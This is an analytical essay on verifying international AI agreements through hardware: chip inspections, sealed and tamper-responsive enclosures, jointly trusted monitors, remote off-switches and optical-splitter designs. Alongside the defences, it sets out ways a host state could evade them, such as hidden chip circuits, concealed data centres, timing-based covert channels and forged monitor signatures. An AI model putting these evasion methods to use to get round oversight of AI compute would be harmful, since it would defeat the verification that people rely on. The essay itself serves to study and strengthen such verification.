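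All of Baker's figures also assume that an inspector who examines an altered chip will recognise it. If that happens only with probability *q*, M/N in the formula becomes q · M/N. Shavit's original formula has a similar factor because a chip may not yet have recorded any evidence when the inspector arrives. Baker leaves that factor out because it hardly changes the result, but a factor for missed tampering could change it a great deal. In the example with 10 million chips, inspectors who recognise tampering one time in ten need about 23,000 checks instead of 2,300. If they never recognise it, *q* is zero and no sample is large enough.

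### What the checks would cost

Baker estimates the disruption from inspections as a share of gross world product. If a violation requires 10,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to check about 0.023% of all chips annually, however many there are. If each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and AI chips generate all of the world's output, the loss is 0.006% of that output. Baker's estimate for IAEA inspections is 0.002%, assuming that nuclear energy sales make up 0.4% of world output and that the average facility loses two days of production a year.

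On these figures, chip inspections would be about three times as disruptive as nuclear ones, which is close enough for Baker's argument. The assumption that chips produce everything greatly overstates the cost, which leaves a lot of room for error elsewhere. But the figure of 100 idle chips is a guess, and the estimate assumes inspectors can verify a factory's output without stopping production. If they caught tampering only one time in ten, the cost would rise to 0.06%.

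The percentages leave out the cost of building the mechanisms into chips and running them, which Baker hopes research can keep down. They also leave out salaries. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more. Even so, the plan is unlikely to fail because of cost.

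### Can an inspector tell that a chip was altered?

Baker's plan depends on inspectors being able to check chips for hidden circuits, and the evidence since 2023 is discouraging. A leading-edge chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues report that there is no known way to image all the layers without destroying the chip. A laboratory can photograph a layer, strip it off and photograph the next. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so even if dozens of dissected chips are clean, others may contain a hidden circuit.

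Gentler inspection methods reveal less detail. bunniestudios (2024) describes a technique for inspecting chips in place with infrared light. Its wavelength is far larger than the smallest features of a leading-edge chip, so the images can't show each transistor.

Shavit was more hopeful, arguing that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. This is partly compatible with the view of Harack and colleagues because the attacks are different. Opening a finished chip to reach its wiring may well leave marks, but adding a circuit to the design leaves none, since the chip looks exactly as it did when it left the factory. Shavit concedes that collusion between the chipmaker and the host would add difficulties. Harack and colleagues are also less confident about packaging, and think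 tamper evidence is very hard to achieve against a state with time and money.

Inspectors could instead dissect a random sample. In the example with 10 million chips, they would have to destroy only about 2,300 a year. But they would need a trustworthy design to compare the images with, and chip designs are among the industry's most valuable secrets. Even with the design, the comparison is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

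Sampling also fails if the host needs to alter only one chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single rigged chip that lets an outsider into a protected group of chips and exposes the data inside. To have a 90% chance of finding one bad chip, inspectors would have to examine 90% of all chips.

Baker did not claim that the problem was solved. The first preparation is a call for research on checking hardware, and the conclusion follows only if that research succeeds. The objection does not refute this conditional argument, but the argument gives much less reason for optimism if inspectors cannot examine the chips that matter most.

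Sealing chips soon after manufacture could help with part of the problem. According to bunniestudios' 2023 post, all existing ways of inspecting chips have a "Time Of Check" problem: someone can tamper with the chip after the inspection. If inspectors sealed each chip or circuit board in an enclosure as it left the factory, they would later have to check whether the enclosure was intact. That is easier than checking billions of transistors and doesn't require the secret design. In the formula, a good seal would raise *q* for any attack that involves opening the enclosure. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the fact that no one has defeated a seal is little evidence that it is strong.

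A seal could not show that the chip was sound when inspectors sealed it. Britain and Norway met this initialisation problem with their mock bomb. Seals also come too late for chips already in use. Each repair would require opening the enclosure and sealing it again.

A cruder solution is to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this whenever the available methods can't give enough assurance about what chips are doing. Inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that the chips stayed off. Inspectors would not need to know what is inside the chips, but the host would lose all permitted uses of them too.

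### The sites that nobody declared

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. No state is known to have tried to take a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. The safeguards did fail to reveal secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while those agreements were in force.

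Iraq came closest to building a bomb. Part of its secret programme was in buildings next to the declared facilities that inspectors visited, and other governments learned how far it had got only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Seals could not have revealed the programme, because the work could go on without breaking any of them.

The negotiators of the standard agreements had left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites. They also thought that most states could not build a complete secret fuel cycle and that states would not accept inspectors with wide access. After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that has ratified it. Baker considers the protocol largely successful but nearly untested. The agency still depends on tips. In three of the four countries where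 it investigated secret facilities, it did so mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look.

Secret data centres may be harder to confirm than secret enrichment plants. Centrifuges scatter uranium particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, and Baker knows of nothing comparable for AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest looking for heat, electricity use and unusual imports, but they also list ways to evade each method. A host could build underground, pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power station or use older chips.

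Even a well-founded suspicion may not lead to an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied inspection rules in 33 treaties, write that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected state has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger special inspections automatically.

Chips have an advantage over uranium because very few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could count every chip leaving their factories and compare the total with the number at declared sites. A shortfall at those sites would suggest a secret data centre before anyone had located it. Unless the count started early, inspectors would need to trace the chips already sold. Nvidia, the largest supplier, shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023.

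## Sealed enclosures and jointly trusted monitors in AI data centres

Inspectors who can't tell whether someone has altered a finished chip can still monitor what goes into it and what comes out. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore treat the chip as a black box and put trusted equipment around it. According to Baker and colleagues, chipmakers compete on speed and have little reason to sacrifice any of it for security, and flaws in finished hardware are usually permanent. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features for protecting data on a chip. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues add that a separate monitor can be much simpler than an AI chip, come from a supplier the inspector trusts, and be installed in existing data centres.

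### Monitoring one rack of servers

Suppose a host declares that a rack of servers runs only an existing chatbot, and the inspector wants to be sure the rack isn't helping to train a forbidden model. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the two sides first agree on a monitoring device, such as a network tap, which copies data passing between the servers, or a power sensor, which records how much electricity the chips draw. Both sides use the same published design and keep it as simple as possible.

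The host then has to certify the devices by scanning them for extra parts, taking apart a random sample and overseeing their manufacture. It also keeps them off the internet and restricts how much data they can send, so that the inspector can't use them for spying or sabotage.

The host might interfere with a device once it is in the rack, so the inspector puts each device in a tamper-evident enclosure and returns regularly to examine a random sample of the enclosures.

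The recordings contain the host's trade secrets, so the inspector can't take them away. They go to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides secure. The inspector supplies and runs the computers. The host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches the operators for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information goes out.

The cluster repeats randomly chosen pieces of the declared work to see whether they give the declared results. With power sensors, it also compares the amount of computing that the declared work required with the amount that the chips' power use suggests. If the second amount is much larger, that would mean the rack had also done undeclared work.

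| Step in the data centre | Nuclear counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree on one simple monitor | Britain and Norway's joint information barrier | A tap handles far more data than a radiation detector |
| The host scans the monitors and dismantles a sample | The host's right to examine inspectors' neutron detectors under New START | There may be millions of monitors |
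| The inspector encloses the monitors and checks a sample | IAEA seals on the agency's own instruments | An intact enclosure doesn't show what the chips were doing |
| A jointly secured cluster analyses the data | The closed unit that showed "pass" or "fail" in the Trilateral Initiative | The cluster receives a copy of the secret itself |

The last two rows matter most. Uranium in a sealed cask stays as the inspector counted it, but a server can switch from permitted to forbidden work when someone loads different software, without anyone opening it. A seal on the server would therefore preserve little of what an inspector had verified. The seal has to protect the monitor instead, and the monitor has to record continuously.

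The secrets also differ. Radiation readings give only clues to a warhead's design, but a tap may copy an AI model itself, and anyone with the copy can run it. Copying leaves the original in place, so no count or seal would reveal the theft.

Even power readings can reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues report that someone who samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even if the chip encrypts its work. Aggregated readings don't carry the same risk and still show roughly how much computing took place. The host will therefore want coarse readings, but the inspector would learn more about what kind of work the chips did from finer ones.

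The taps also face practical problems. A tap between servers would receive around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a sample or process the data as they arrive. Taps between chips would capture more of the work, but they would have to handle terabytes a second, and engineers would need to redesign some of the industry's most advanced and secretive components to fit them. According to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication.

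The analysis is the least developed part of the scheme. Baker and colleagues call it "an unsolved problem" to confirm from tapped data that a cluster ran only the declared program. A host might, for example, submit training code that just copies the expected results from a file. Research on power readings has started with single chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200, covering 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

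Baker and colleagues expect outside monitoring to work best where leaving a small fraction of the computing undeclared doesn't matter much. That fraction could become more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

### Pods, shipping containers and whole buildings

An enclosure can surround much more than a monitor. Harack and colleagues compare three sizes.

The smallest enclosure would hold a *pod*, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together on one task. Nvidia already sells a rack-sized machine with 72 chips. All traffic in or out would pass through a gateway that both sides have checked, so nobody would need to tap the enormous flow of data between the chips inside. A gap of a few feet around the pod would make it harder for signals to leak to other equipment.

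The largest enclosure is the whole data centre. Inspectors would compare the building and its wiring with the declared design, then monitor the doors and network connections. American inspectors did something similar at the Votkinsk missile factory, but inspectors at a data centre would also have to look for hidden radio links. Harack and colleagues point out that transmitters keep getting smaller and easier to hide, which makes it harder to prove that a building has no secret connection.

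A shipping container full of chips is a more speculative option, meant for armed forces that won't reveal where their computers are. Both sides would inspect the container at a shared facility, and the host could then take it anywhere, as long as the container kept sending signals to show that nobody had opened it. An inspector might still find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and timing when its sensors registered the disturbance. The host could reduce this risk with shielding and less precise sensors.

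If the two sides test a device one after the other, whoever has it last can alter it. Britain and Norway ran into this problem when both sides lost sight of the bag of seals. To avoid it, the two sides have to test the device together and keep watching it until it is in place, which the shared facility allows them to do.

Large enclosures need repairs more often because they hold more chips. If each chip independently has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 72 chips has a 1 − 0.95^72 chance, or about 97.5%, of needing a repair that year. Either an inspector attends each repair or the host installs spare chips and leaves the broken ones inside. Large enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular chip, but a single successful break-in exposes everything in them.

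When inspectors open an enclosure, they could identify the chips by comparing the adhesive glitter on them with earlier photographs. Harack and colleagues credit this idea to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Glitter requires no secret key and no help from the chipmaker, but an inspector has to be in front of the chip to check it, so a chip that reports to a register over the internet would still need a key.

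### Enclosures that react to tampering

Other designs put the AI chip and its monitor in the same box. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FlexHEG, in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks the data going in and out. This processor could certify, for instance, that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount.

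The enclosure could be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive, depending on what the agreement has to achieve. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what chips have done so far. A host could break some older seals, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on a large share of its chips. Petrie and Aarne think nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt, since data centres typically have such cameras already.

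Tamper evidence doesn't help against a host that no longer cares about being caught. Iran openly cut the seals at Natanz, and a state that left an AI agreement could do the same and then use its chips as it liked. A tamper-responsive enclosure is meant to prevent this by disabling the chips before anyone can reach them.

One way to build a sealed enclosure is to run a fine mesh of wire through the walls and measure its electrical resistance continuously. Drilling through the mesh changes the reading, and the device erases its secret keys so that nobody can use them to forge reports. The device could also disable the AI chip by releasing a surge of electricity from capacitors, tripping thousands of one-way switches inside the chip, or igniting a reactive material on its surface. The capacitors are the easiest to add to existing chips, but the switches have to be part of the chip's design.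 The sensors need a battery in case someone cuts the power.

A cheaper variant derives the secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh. Damaging the mesh destroys the key, so this design needs no battery. But reading the key can take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds, so a fast attack might succeed between readings.

Cooling is also difficult, because an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and any opening for air or water could also let tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or keeping the cooling liquid in a closed loop that transfers its heat out through the enclosure wall.

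The strongest evidence that such enclosures can work comes from smaller devices that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under the US government's standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though someone did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), researchers haven't yet tested these protections extensively on the powerful chips that train AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites Happel's 2026 proposal for a tamper-proof AI chip enclosure.

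Petrie and Aarne give cost targets rather than measured costs. They guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. They estimate that if a manufacturer built the system into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones from the most advanced AI work. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

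*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip, so that an attacker can't unlock the chip by defeating just one. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the tens of billions on a chip. However, this brings back the problem of checking the inside of a finished chip.

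### Who controls the off switch?

A mechanism that can disable chips gives power to whoever controls it. A rival state might use it to shut down the host's economy in a dispute unrelated to AI. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse".

The proposal includes three safeguards. Several major states would have to approve any rule that the chips enforce. The tamper response would be separate from the monitoring processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. States could also use the devices only for verification, without enforcement.

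Requiring approval from several states would stop one hostile government from acting alone, but it creates other risks that depend on the voting rule. A majority rule would let a host's rivals outvote it, and giving every major state a veto would let the host block any new rule aimed at itself. A state could also use its veto to harm others. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive a software update about every three months. If each update needed unanimous approval, any one state could stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

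Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement for chips that need regular licences. A known group of the host's own chips would issue the licences, and the inspector would monitor all communication with that group. The inspector would learn which chips were in use but couldn't switch them off. This is closer to nuclear practice, where an IAEA seal reveals a violation and governments decide how to respond. A host seems much more likely to accept this arrangement, but could also leave the agreement and keep its chips running.

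### Letting each side use its own processor

The monitors described so far contain electronics that both sides have to trust. Naci Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, argues that jointly trusted electronics are the wrong goal, because arms control researchers have pursued them for three decades and failed. This is slightly too harsh, since Britain and Norway's barrier worked in the laboratory, though it was never ready for a real inspection. Cankaya and four colleagues propose that each side bring a processor that only it trusts, and that the two sides check each other's.

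Their design depends on the passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre between two others. One type is simply two strands of glass fused together. It has no transistors or software in which to hide anything, so both sides can inspect it. The system would work like this:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through optical fibre, and a splitter sends a copy to the inspector's processor.
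2. The processor turns the traffic into *hashes*, short strings that would change if anyone altered the data but don't reveal them. It sends only the hashes to the inspector.
3. A splitter on this outgoing line gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives. The host calculates the same hashes on its own processor and can see if the inspector's has sent anything extra.
4. Optical isolators, which let light through in one direction only, prevent the host from interfering with the line.

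The inspector can later ask for some of the original data to be checked in a secure facility. If the host changes the data before handing them over, the hashes won't match.

A dishonest host might still smuggle results out of the data centre by varying the timing of its messages. On a line that carries one gigabit a second, this could transmit up to about 82,000 bits a second. The device would therefore hold messages for perhaps ten milliseconds and send them on with new timing. It would also overwrite the parts of each message that could carry a code. Some of those parts have to be random, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two numbers.

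Cankaya's team has tested the design only in software simulation. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time, because most are already on the market. They estimate that 100,000 chips serving a chatbot would need a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, and devices costing a few thousand dollars can handle twice that.

The design controls what leaves a data centre much better than what enters it. A host could hide instructions in ordinary-looking requests and run forbidden work, though it would have trouble getting the results out. The inspector's processor also handles the host's raw traffic before hashing it, so the host would probably not let anyone take the processor away afterwards, just as the host of a warhead inspection wouldn't release a used information barrier.

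The splitters are useless if the host runs another cable around them, so someone has to watch the site. Cankaya regards seals and secret keys in hardware as helpful but doesn't want them to be the only protection against tampering. Cameras, sensors or guards should monitor the equipment for as long as it is in use, because nobody knows everything a capable state can do. Johnston's point about undetected defeats of seals supports this caution.

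One critic objected that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, since a government and a company could collude to build a data centre without the inspector's knowledge. Cankaya agreed but treated undeclared data centres as a separate and largely political problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* also leaves this problem out. Glass splitters don't help inspectors find undeclared data centres, though they can make declared ones easier to monitor.

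### Digital signatures need maintenance too

Almost all of these monitors rely on cryptography to show that their records are genuine. Harack and colleagues expect that individual algorithms will need to be replaced with post-quantum ones, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The new algorithms need more computing, but only a little compared with what the AI systems use.

Someone who could forge a monitor's digital signature could supply false records without touching its enclosure. The seal would be intact, so the inspector would have no reason to look further. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash algorithms at once, so that a forger would have to defeat them all.

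Inspectors would still need a way to update or replace the monitors. Updates are convenient when there are millions of devices, but each update gives an attacker a chance to install different software, and both sides would have to check the new software as carefully as they checked the old.
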